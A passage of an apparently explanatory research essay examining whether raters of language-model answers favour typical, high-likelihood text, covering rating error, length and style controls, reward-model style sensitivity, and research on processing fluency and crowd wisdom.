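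The pattern could arise even if likelihood had nothing to do with quality. HelpSteer includes many classification and extraction prompts, whose answers may be only a few words long. Average likelihood varies widely when it is taken over a few tokens, and a one-word answer is usually either right or wrong. These prompts may therefore produce pairs of answers that differ widely in likelihood and are rarely close in correctness.

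### How much error would explain the whole estimate?

Among tied pairs, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in typicality wins about 59% of the time. That effect is too large for trivial rating error and a weak correlation to explain together.

To see what could, suppose that the helpfulness and correctness ratings both measure $Q$, each with independent error of variance $s^2$. If an answer in a tied pair leads by one standard deviation in typicality, its average lead in helpfulness is

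$$m = \frac{\rho s}{\sqrt{(1+s^2)(2+s^2-2\rho^2)}}$$

in standard deviations of the remaining variation in helpfulness. If every tied pair had a winner, the answer would win with probability $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Many pairs had no winner, though, because both answers got the same helpfulness rating. HelpSteer's 37,120 answers would form very roughly 50,000 pairs, but only 28,283 went into the larger regression. The share without a winner was probably higher still among pairs tied on correctness, since correctness and helpfulness ratings are so closely correlated. Dropping ties makes a small average lead look bigger, because the side that is slightly ahead wins a larger share of the remaining pairs than of all pairs.

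The table shows the error variance needed to produce a 59% win rate without any bias, first if every tied pair had a winner and then if only a third did. The one-third figure is a guess, and all the results are illustrative calculations.

| Correlation of typicality with quality (ρ) | Error variance needed if every tied pair had a winner | Error variance needed if a third of tied pairs had a winner |
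|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 0.3 | no amount is enough | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | no amount is enough | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | about 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Estimates of the rating error vary widely. If HelpSteer's two ratings had equal, independent errors, their correlation of 0.85 would imply an error variance of about 0.17. The first-round agreement of 0.47 in HelpSteer2 would imply about 1.1. For rating error to explain the whole estimate, typicality would need a correlation with quality of between 0.28 and 0.65, depending on which error variance is right and how many pairs had winners.

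Among answers from a single model, a correlation near the bottom of that range is plausible, but one at the top would be surprising. Even with a weak correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, and $s^2 = 0.5$, error alone would account for between a third and two thirds of the typical answer's advantage over an even chance. The size of the estimate therefore makes it less likely that rating error explains the whole effect, but error probably contributes to the 0.57.

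Raters can disagree without anyone being wrong, so their agreement is an imperfect guide to error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements in HelpSteer2 and another dataset and found that over 75% involved matters such as unclear prompts or preferences for more or less detail. An error variance of 1.1 is therefore probably too high.

Rating errors may also lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent ratings in two preference datasets were systematically skewed. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent raters in HelpSteer also favored or penalized conventional text, the calculations above would be skewed too, and no one can know in which direction without checking.

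### When one impression affects both ratings

The same person rated each answer's helpfulness and correctness, so one rating may have influenced the other. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to a 1920 study by Edward Thorndike and repeats a common definition, that an overall judgement affects judgements of particular attributes even when there is enough evidence to judge them separately.

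In HelpSteer, raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness seem to be related. If its ratings were as unreliable as those in the first round of HelpSteer2, and the errors on the two scales were independent, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness could be at most 0.47. It was actually 0.85. HelpSteer's raters may have been more consistent than this comparison assumes, but it is also likely that raters who were too generous on one scale were too generous on the other.

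A halo effect can hide a real bias. Suppose a familiar style makes an answer seem both more helpful and more correct, so that each unit of typicality raises its helpfulness rating by 0.30 and its correctness rating by 0.20. An analyst who compares answers with equal correctness ratings removes 0.20 of the effect and finds a weight of only 0.10 on typicality. If familiarity raised both ratings equally, the analyst would find no bias.

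A halo effect can also make the bias look larger than it is. Suppose a flawed answer uses technical vocabulary, which tends to be less probable, and this impresses raters so much that they rate it as correct as a plain, accurate answer. If the vocabulary raises the flawed answer's helpfulness rating by less, raters will score the plain answer as more helpful. They prefer it because it is better, but it is also more typical, so the regression counts their choice as evidence of a preference for typicality.

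*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) shows that style can distort correctness ratings in this way. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. When models wrote less assertively, crowdworkers thought factual errors had become more common, but the study's expert estimate was that they had become rarer. So when two answers have equal correctness ratings, one might be confident and the other more accurate but hesitant. This could push $\alpha$ up or down, depending on which answer is more typical and how much confidence raises the helpfulness rating.

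### Why choices alone can't separate bias from quality

Better ratings would reduce these problems, but a more basic one would remain. Write $\ell$ for an answer's log-probability. For any number $\alpha'$, the reward in Zhang and colleagues' model can be split differently:

$$r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,\ell \;=\; \left[r_{\text{true}} + (\alpha-\alpha')\,\ell\right] + \alpha'\,\ell$$

The part in brackets is a new version of true usefulness, and $\alpha'$ is a new typicality weight. Each answer's total is unchanged, so the predicted choices are too. If $\alpha'$ is zero, raters have no bias, and typical answers really are more useful. If $\alpha'$ is twice $\alpha$, raters are twice as biased, and typical answers are less useful than they were under the original $\alpha$. Collecting more preference pairs wouldn't show which version is right, because all of them would fit the data equally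 well.

Zhang and colleagues adopt one view of usefulness by assuming that answers with equal correctness ratings are equally useful. Raters' choices can't confirm that assumption, because it is about what counts as useful.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who always orders coffee may love it, or may hate it and be very bad at getting what they want.

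Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation also fails, because some absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible one. For example, describing a person who wants the exact opposite of what we think, and who reliably chooses what they want least, takes about as much code as describing an ordinary person. They conclude that we need assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about what people want or how they reason.

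An outside judgement of quality, such as the physician's in the dizziness example, could fill that gap for preference pairs. A second rating from the same crowd would be less useful, since those raters might overrate the familiar explanation again.

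## How much of the preference is for length, formatting or clear prose?

Typical answers may be longer than unusual ones, use fewer technical words or read more smoothly. If raters respond to one of these features, and answers with it tend to have high probability under a base model, then in a regression that omits the feature, the estimated effect of typicality will include the feature's effect. Some of these features also make an answer better, so finding that one explains the preference doesn't show whether raters are biased.

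### How length gets into the measure

Averaging log-probability over tokens stops long answers from looking unusual merely because they are long, but it doesn't remove every effect of length. The opening of a text is the hardest part to predict, since the base model has little to go on. Suppose the opening costs an extra $c$ nats in total and every token costs $s$ nats besides. The average surprise of an answer with $T$ tokens is then

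$$s + \frac{c}{T}$$

With the invented values $s = 1.9$ and $c = 10$, a 10-token answer averages 2.9 nats per token and a 200-token answer averages 1.95. The short answer looks less typical by 0.95 nats per token, even though its wording is just as conventional.

The same effect explains the 6.2 nats per token that Nik Khah and Bahreini got for the one-word story "Silence" before they put the writing prompt in front of it.

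Zhang and colleagues' measure also takes the prompt into account, so it avoids the worst of this. Some dependence on length probably remains, because a prompt seldom determines how an answer will begin. Padding, such as a closing paragraph that repeats the main points, also makes an answer look more typical because it adds many predictable tokens.

Using total log-probability would have the opposite effect, because 50 extra tokens at 1.9 nats each lower the total by 95 nats. If raters like long answers, averaging log-probability per token may therefore inflate the typicality weight α, while using the total would tend to hide it or even make it negative.

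### Do people prefer longer answers?

In ordinary comparisons, people choose the longer answer a little more often. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate based on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. A language model following a rule to favour the longer answer matched 57.1% of the visitors' votes, and 57.7% of the choices in PRISM, another collection of human preferences.

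In HelpSteer's tied pairs, the more typical answer wins about as often as the longer one, but a rough calculation suggests that the preference for typicality is not just a preference for length. If gaps in length follow a bell curve, the longer answer's 57% win rate corresponds to a weight of about 0.36 per standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.35 for typicality on the same log-odds scale. Length could explain all of that 0.35 only if it were almost perfectly correlated with typicality. With a correlation of 0.3, it would contribute $0.36 \times 0.3 = 0.11$, or about a third.

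HelpSteer's raters may also care less about length than Arena's voters do. Once correctness is known, their ratings for verbosity, coherence and complexity together add almost nothing to predictions of helpfulness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) likewise found that length and other features had weak effects individually in Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, although combinations of them mattered more.

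Leaderboards have a practical reason to separate length from quality, since a model could climb the rankings by writing more. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added a control for length and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The method extends the Bradley–Terry model with a term for the difference in style, $\Delta Z$:

$$\text{log-odds that A beats B} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot \Delta Z$$

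Here $\beta$ is the strength of each model and $\gamma$ contains the style weights. Arena, as the site is now called, reports that length was the dominant style factor and formatting features had much smaller effects. In August 2024, adjusting for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on difficult prompts and lifted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to third.

Later work also controls for other features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues on the Arena team, adds a control for how emotionally expressive an answer is.

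But a large weight on length in such a regression doesn't prove bias. The term $\beta$ gives each model a single strength, so it can't capture differences in quality among that model's answers. If the model's longer answers are also more thorough, $\gamma$ includes some of the credit for thoroughness. Style control estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting, which doesn't settle whether voters should have ignored length.

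There is good reason not to ignore length entirely. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work finding that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information. It also reports that an uncorrected reward model's scores rise little beyond roughly 100 tokens. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming a linear relationship, which would miss this flattening. An answer's second sentence is more likely than its twentieth to add something the user needs.

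More complete answers can also be worse. In another experiment that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, training a model to satisfy a checklist raised judges' ratings of its answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. The same judges rated those answers lower than the original model's on factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training run, so it shows only that completeness can rise while quality falls.

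### What happens when only the style changes

Votes on existing answers can't separate padding from content, but rewriting an answer to change one surface feature at a time can come closer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery this way. Their experiment doesn't test typicality directly, which would require changing how predictable an answer is.

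In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Participants compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For length, formatting and jargon, the prompts were 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Three paid participants judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority vote decided the result.

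Four reward models scored the same pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the raters favoured the version with more of the feature, and the share in which the models did.

| Feature added | People | Reward models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 26 points |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 27 points |
| List formatting | about the same as reward models | 89.5% | close to zero |

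The human percentages match 30 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 91 for jargon, with ties and split votes excluded from the totals. The sampling error is about ten points either way for length and eight for jargon, so the gaps are probably not due to chance. Participants often disagreed, which the majority votes don't show. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three participants made the same choice in only about 14 of the 89 pairs.

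People's dislike of the longer version is consistent with the 57% figure from Arena because the two concern different kinds of length. GPT-4o wrote the longer version under an instruction to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, which is close to a request for padding. In a sample from the paper, a plain ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a 41-word sentence that mentions "muscular fortification". The longer sentence adds a few details but is much harder to read. Outside the experiment, longer answers often contain more information.

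The same contrast is larger for jargon. In 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined from the reward models' training data, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, where the content stayed roughly fixed, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One plausible explanation, which the paper also offers, is that jargon occurs alongside other features in natural answers. Someone who uses technical terms may know the subject better, and raters may like the knowledge despite the terms. However, the training data mixes labels from different sources, so the 54.4% doesn't reflect only human preferences.

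The preference against jargon is especially hard to separate from a preference for typicality. A base model gives rare technical words a low probability, so raters who avoid them will tend to choose the more typical answer. The rewriting instruction specified a technically proficient audience, but the judges were members of the public. A reader who prefers "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis" is choosing the answer she can use, but her choice would count toward α in the regression on typicality.

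The preference for lists was strong among people too. Lists probably deserve some of this preference, since they make separate points easy to find. But the researchers told participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made lists seem more important than usual. In the training data, an answer with a list beat one without only 65.5% of the time. The paper's appendix also gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing formatting should be. This may be only a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, some of the supposedly plain versions may still have contained lists.

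Formatting could make α larger or smaller, depending on the prompts and the base model. A base model may assign a low probability to the start of a list in the middle of ordinary prose, but once two items have appeared, a third is easy to predict.

Vagueness probably lowers α, the estimated taste for typicality. A general statement that exercise supports health and well-being is easier to predict than a specific claim about visceral fat, so raters who want specifics will often choose the less probable answer. Controlling for vagueness could therefore raise α.

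Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness with 100 questions about research on language processing. The questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged the pairs of answers themselves. The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, far more often than the researchers preferred it. The researchers' preferences are less general than the human results for length and jargon, because they knew what they were testing and experts naturally want detail when reading about their own field.

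### When a model's taste looks like a human one

People in the experiment disliked both padding and jargon, but the reward models scored padded answers higher and gave jargon little penalty. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Language models acting as judges also chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

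Training can turn a small imbalance in the data into such an excess. If the chosen answers contain slightly more jargon than the rejected ones, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring answers with jargon higher. It may then do the same when the jargon adds nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that further training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length in the preference data. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that training made language-model judges of short stories more sensitive to length.

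Newer reward models are still sensitive to style. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers from Arena votes in which style and preference conflicted. The models gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 20% to 51% of pairs. Any style-sensitive model would do badly on a set built around such conflicts, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use, but they show that reward models can differ greatly from voters in these cases.

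A chatbot's wordiness is therefore poor evidence that its raters liked wordy answers. The same caution applies to conventional answers, because a reward model or a language-model judge could favour them much more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from.

### Is easy reading a merit?

Clear prose is harder to dismiss as a surface feature, because clarity is part of what makes an explanation good. If two explanations of dizziness make the same true claims, the one that takes three readings to understand is worse for most users. If clear sentences also tend to be probable, then typicality deserves some positive weight ($\alpha^{*} > 0$) even among equally correct answers.

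Raters can feel that they have understood an answer when they haven't. Familiar phrasing can make a weak argument easy to accept, and the processing-fluency explanation of typicality bias relies on this kind of mistake. A rater who says an answer was clearer may have understood it better or only found it pleasant to read, and she could make the same choice in either case.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, come close to isolating the effect of phrasing. They took passages from research papers written in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to improve them, using prompts common among researchers. Twenty researchers in natural language processing each compared 20 pairs of original and edited passages, and two of them judged each of the 200 pairs.

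Readers rated the edited versions clearer than the human originals by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −2 to +2, a moderate effect (0.38 standard deviations). The edited versions also led by 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity (whether the writing seemed genuine) and 0.08 for trustworthiness, though the lead for trustworthiness was not statistically significant. The averages for authenticity and trustworthiness were small, but readers were split. Some clearly favoured the human originals on these two qualities, while others strongly preferred the edited versions.

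The experts were reading about their own field, and the two versions were meant to make the same points. Their preference for the edited versions is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance of the subject or a difference in ideas. Several of the prompts also asked for better readability or coherence, so the edits were supposed to make the text clearer.

However, the study measured how clear the text seemed, not how much readers understood or remembered. Its 400 ratings also came from only 20 people, who differed a good deal, so the averages are less certain than they would be with 400 independent ratings. For the pilot study, Miletić and Falk chose the pairs whose two versions differed most, so lighter edits might have had less effect.

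Across the larger set of 3,000 passages, the edited versions used longer and more complex words, so the clearer versions were not plainer, though their vocabulary was less varied and included many familiar terms. Miletić and Falk didn't score the passages with a base model, so we don't know from this study how much more typical the clearer versions were. The study supports treating perceived clarity as a separate feature in a regression and using comprehension questions to test how much of that clarity is real.

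The disagreement over trustworthiness also matters for the choice of standard, because a single clarity score would not account for what a user wants from the text. The edited paragraph may be better if she wants to grasp a method quickly, but polished wording could remove the signs she needs to judge how confident the scientist was.

### The cost of removing too much

Length is partly a merit, so a developer who removes all of its influence will also remove some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a finding by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), from *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, that accuracy fell after two common corrections for length. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. One correction balances the training data so that longer answers no longer win more often. The other gives the reward model two outputs, trains one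 to absorb the effect of length and uses the other as the quality score.

Bu and colleagues describe length bias as the mistaken assumption that people always prefer longer answers. A correction that treats length as always irrelevant would also be wrong. Someone who asks for a full comparison of two mortgages may need the longer answer, while someone who asks for the capital of Peru doesn't.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) had earlier reported the same difficulty. It tested several ways of reducing reward models' dependence on length, but few did so while keeping good accuracy. Data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was an encouraging exception. Balancing that data lowered the correlation with length while accuracy stayed above chance, so reward models can learn something besides length, at least on some data.

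Annotators' choices may be biased, so factual questions are a better check on these corrections. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%.

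Multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, so the penalty didn't make the model worse at everything. The paper argues that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes up space, and pushed the model toward confident answers, but it didn't test this directly. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52% across four training runs, although even the top of that range is below the unpenalised result.

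A correction can also look successful in one test and fail in another. The same paper examined a method that estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, the method lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers to school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

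*One Bias After Another* found signs that some newer reward models overcorrect for length bias. It compared an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem with a concise correct answer and with a wordy correct one. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was wordy, but some newer ones did worse, which means they penalised correct answers for their length.

The paper's goal is to remove the effect of length on reward only between equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone can't put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. Even this limited goal is too strict for open-ended questions, where two correct answers can differ in how much useful detail they give. A correction for typicality would face the same problem with clarity. If a developer subtracted all of α from the reward, the reward would no longer include any credit for answers that are typical because they are easy to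 follow.

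## Are familiar, predictable answers in fact better?

A rater who judges an answer by how familiar it sounds or how easily it reads is reasonable only if familiar or easily read answers tend to be right. Psychologists have studied whether this is true of short factual statements, and language model researchers have studied a related question, whether people rate more probable text higher.

### Ease of reading as evidence of truth

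*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the evidence that people treat processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement, as a sign of truth. In a 1977 experiment, participants rated the truth of statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". In a later session, they gave higher ratings to statements they had heard before than to new ones. In other experiments, people were more likely to believe a statement when it was printed in stronger contrast to its background, or a proverb when it rhymed.

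A feeling of ease can be informative, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out. But repetition alone can produce the same feeling, and people seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart.

Psychologists often treated this reliance on ease as an error. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is usually justified, using Bayes' theorem:

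$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Here $P(\text{true})$ is the share of true statements among those a person has encountered before. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, so the fluency terms cancel and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals $P(\text{true})$. If 90% of the statements someone has encountered are true, a fluent one is true 90% of the time. They count a belief as justified if the process behind it is right more often than chance, so relying on fluency is justified whenever most of what people hear is true. They think this condition usually holds, because speakers mostly say what they believe. They also cite a study that found inaccuracies in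 less than 2% of the cancer information examined, both on Wikipedia and in a professional database.

On this account, people may even rely on fluency too little. In one experiment, students judged about 59% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of fluent statements are true, people who accept 60% of them judge correctly 58% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$), while people who accept all of them judge correctly 90% of the time. Reliance on fluency looks like an error in most experiments because experimenters choose which statements to repeat without regard to truth.

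But in the simplified case, fluency doesn't help the person tell true statements from false ones. The 90% is just the base rate, and a false statement the person has met feels as easy to process as a true one. Fluency helps only if true statements are fluent more often than false ones, and Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect this. There is one true figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of false ones, so each false figure should be repeated less often. True statements also fit together, and experiments suggest that people process coherent material more easily.

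The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In the first, ordinary reading, true statements are fluent twice as often as false ones. In the second, a topic with a popular myth, the pattern is reversed.

| | Ordinary reading | Topic with a popular myth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that are true | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a true statement is fluent | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a false statement is fluent | 0.30 | 0.60 |
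| Chance that a fluent statement is true | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Chance that a non-fluent statement is true | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The 0.89 comes from $0.48/(0.48+0.06)$ and the 0.33 from $0.15/(0.15+0.30)$. In ordinary reading, knowing that a statement is fluent raises the chance that it is true from 80% to 89%. On the topic with the myth, it lowers the chance from 50% to 33%, so someone who trusts fluent statements does worse than someone who flips a coin.

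### Choosing between two answers

A rater usually has to choose between two answers, not decide whether to believe one. Suppose exactly one of them is true and exactly one reads easily, and that whether one reads easily doesn't depend on the other. The odds that the easy answer is the true one are then

$$\frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,[1 - P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})]}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,[1 - P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})]}$$

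With the numbers for ordinary reading, the odds that the easier answer is right are $0.42/0.12$, a probability of 78%. With the numbers for the myth, the probability is 22%. The formula no longer includes the share of true statements in the world, so when true and false answers are equally fluent, the odds are even. Reber and Unkelbach's main condition, that most statements people meet are true, is therefore not enough to justify a rater's preference for the easier answer.

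A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper offered a different counterexample, which counts all possible statements. Suppose one possible statement in a thousand is true, and that a third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. Then only about a quarter of fluent statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that their argument concerns only statements a person has already encountered.

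The reviewer's numbers actually support preferring familiar answers. Under them, a statement that isn't fluent has less than one chance in a thousand of being true, so a familiar answer is far more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one, even though it is probably false. But those numbers describe all possible statements, and a language model's unusual answers aren't a random sample of them. Such answers might be true 5% of the time or 80% of the time, and Reber and Unkelbach say explicitly that their analysis doesn't justify disbelieving something new. A rater who compares the blood-pressure explanation of dizziness with one she has never heard needs to know how often each kind of explanation is right.

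### How well do people learn what ease means?

If people rely on ease of processing because it has led them to correct answers, they should stop when it no longer does. Unkelbach tested this in *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (2006), using a recognition memory task in which participants judged whether items were "old" (seen before) or "new". Easily processed items normally seem old, but during training Unkelbach made "old" the correct answer for the harder items. Afterwards, participants were more likely to answer "old" for hard items than for easy ones. This happened both when colour contrast made items hard to process and when participants had to rotate them mentally.

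Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 follow-up with true and false statements. When all the easy-to-read statements in training were obviously false, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold", participants later trusted hard-to-read statements more. The effect carried over to another source of ease, as participants who had learned to distrust high-contrast statements also distrusted repeated ones.

These results suggest that people's trust in fluency comes from experience, as the lens model predicts. Participants could revise that trust because the training statements were easy to check against common knowledge, so they could tell which were false. A rater who never finds out which of her chosen answers were wrong cannot learn this way.

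Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, measured how well ease of recognition predicts facts about the world. They timed 160 students as they decided whether they recognised the names of American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires. Among pairs of recognised names, they counted how often the one recognised faster also had the higher population, revenue, sales or wealth. They left out pairs whose times differed by less than a tenth of a second, a difference people can hardly notice. The name recognised faster had the higher figure in 66% of pairs for cities and 58% for companies and artists, compared with 50% for guessing.

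Two further studies tested whether people could sense the difference in speed, and whether their guesses agreed with it.

| | Faster name had the higher value | Name that felt faster had the higher value | Guesses that favoured the faster name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 64% | 65% | 74% |
| Companies | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Music artists | 55% | 52% | 68% |

People's guesses agreed with ease more often for artists than for companies, even though ease was a worse guide to artists' sales. Following a weak cue isn't necessarily a mistake, and some participants may have used other knowledge that led to the same answer. Still, there is little sign that people closely match their reliance on ease to how well it works. They do better when the difference in speed is large. For cities, the faster name was right 71% of the time when the difference was large and 55% when it was small.

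These studies measured size and wealth, not truth. Ease of recognition helps people judge a city's size because newspapers mention large cities more often, and frequent mentions make a name quicker to recognise. It would be as good a guide to whether a claim is true only if people repeated true claims more often than false ones. Hertwig and colleagues noted in 2008 that hardly anyone had systematically studied how well this ease, or fluency, corresponds to facts about the world.

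In some cases, ease may cause the outcome it predicts. For example, shares with names and ticker codes that were easier to pronounce did better immediately after they went on sale. Similarly, when the standard is user satisfaction, an answer may satisfy the user partly because it is easy to read.

### When repetition stops tracking truth

Repetition can mislead people. In a comparison that Reber and Unkelbach cite, stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths as homicide, but people hear far more about homicides in the news. Advertisers and political campaigns can repeat false claims deliberately, and a person may remember a claim long after forgetting that it came from an advertisement. Common misconceptions also spread without anyone intending to deceive.

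Repetition increases belief in false claims too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not reliable. Whether repetition leads people toward the truth therefore depends on which claims are repeated.

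Knowledge offers limited protection against the effect of repetition on belief. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants already knew. An expert rater may therefore find a familiar error more believable, although she can compare it with the answer she knows.

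The timing of a correction seems to matter. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect fell to 0.10 when participants judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, and it reversed when they had some indication that the statement was false. General warnings just before the final judgement made no detectable difference. A rater may have first seen a stock explanation years ago, so telling her to be careful during the rating session may do little. That is an extrapolation from experiments that mostly used trivia and delays of minutes to weeks.

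Preference data may also strengthen the effect, because raters often see an easy answer beside a hard one. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* reports that earlier research found the effect reliably only when people saw easy and hard statements together.

Machine-written text could weaken the link between ease and truth in two ways. One model can put the same unchecked mistake into thousands of articles, so readers see it repeatedly. Language models can also write false answers as smoothly as true ones. If 90% of both kinds read easily, the odds formula gives even odds, and the rater can't use ease to judge which answer is right. Reber and Unkelbach's argument that speakers usually say what they believe doesn't obviously extend to a program that generates likely text. Their argument dates from 2010, and finding out how well ease tracks truth in what people read now would require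 new measurements.

### The argument from agreement

Another argument for conventional answers is that many people give them. A base model learns from text by many writers, so it tends to assign a high probability to an explanation that many of them repeat. An explanation's typicality therefore roughly reflects how many writers agree on it. If they reached their views independently, their agreement is good evidence that the explanation is right, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers but only one right one.

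Suppose a question has one correct answer and six wrong ones. Each person has a 40% chance of picking the correct answer and a 10% chance of picking each wrong one. Any one person is more likely to be wrong than right, but among a hundred people, the correct answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong answer about 10, so the most popular answer is almost certainly correct.

Now suppose 55% of people share one misconception, 40% know the correct answer and 5% say something else. The most common answer is wrong, and asking more people only makes that result more certain. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that crowds can do worse when their members communicate, presumably because their errors are no longer independent. Writers on the web read and copy one another, so a thousand pages with the same explanation may contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

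Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, designed a voting method for cases where the most popular answer may be wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city there. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help because both groups were about equally confident.

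The method also asks each person to predict how others will answer, and selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Those who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree with them. Those who knew it was not the capital expected to be in the minority, because they understood why others would make the mistake. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual "yes" vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

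Prelec and colleagues illustrate the logic with two possible worlds. In the actual world, where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say it is. If it were the capital, 90% would. People who know these figures but aren't sure which world they live in will predict a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote of 60% is therefore below the prediction, even though "yes" has a clear majority.

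Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Majority voting generally works well, and in the researchers' simulations majorities were right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for individuals. The method corrects the errors majorities make when people share some obvious evidence but only a few have the further evidence that overturns it.

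The professionals who estimated art prices are the closest parallel to raters. They know that most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so a low guess is sensible for an unfamiliar piece. When the true price was $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the piece above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. They all relied on the same knowledge of typical prices, and the vote counted that knowledge once for each person.

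Raters who choose the blood-pressure explanation over the adrenal tumour may all be relying on the same fact, that common causes are more likely than rare ones. That is a good reason, but if twenty raters use it, their agreement still rests on one reason. The surprisingly popular method requires raters to predict what others will choose, so it can't be applied afterwards to ordinary preference pairs, which record only the raters' own choices.

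Differences in skill are another limit. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of people reading spinal X-rays, notes earlier findings that when a group's members differ substantially in skill, their combined decision is worse than the best member's. So one physician with time to think may be a better guide than the most common answer on the web.

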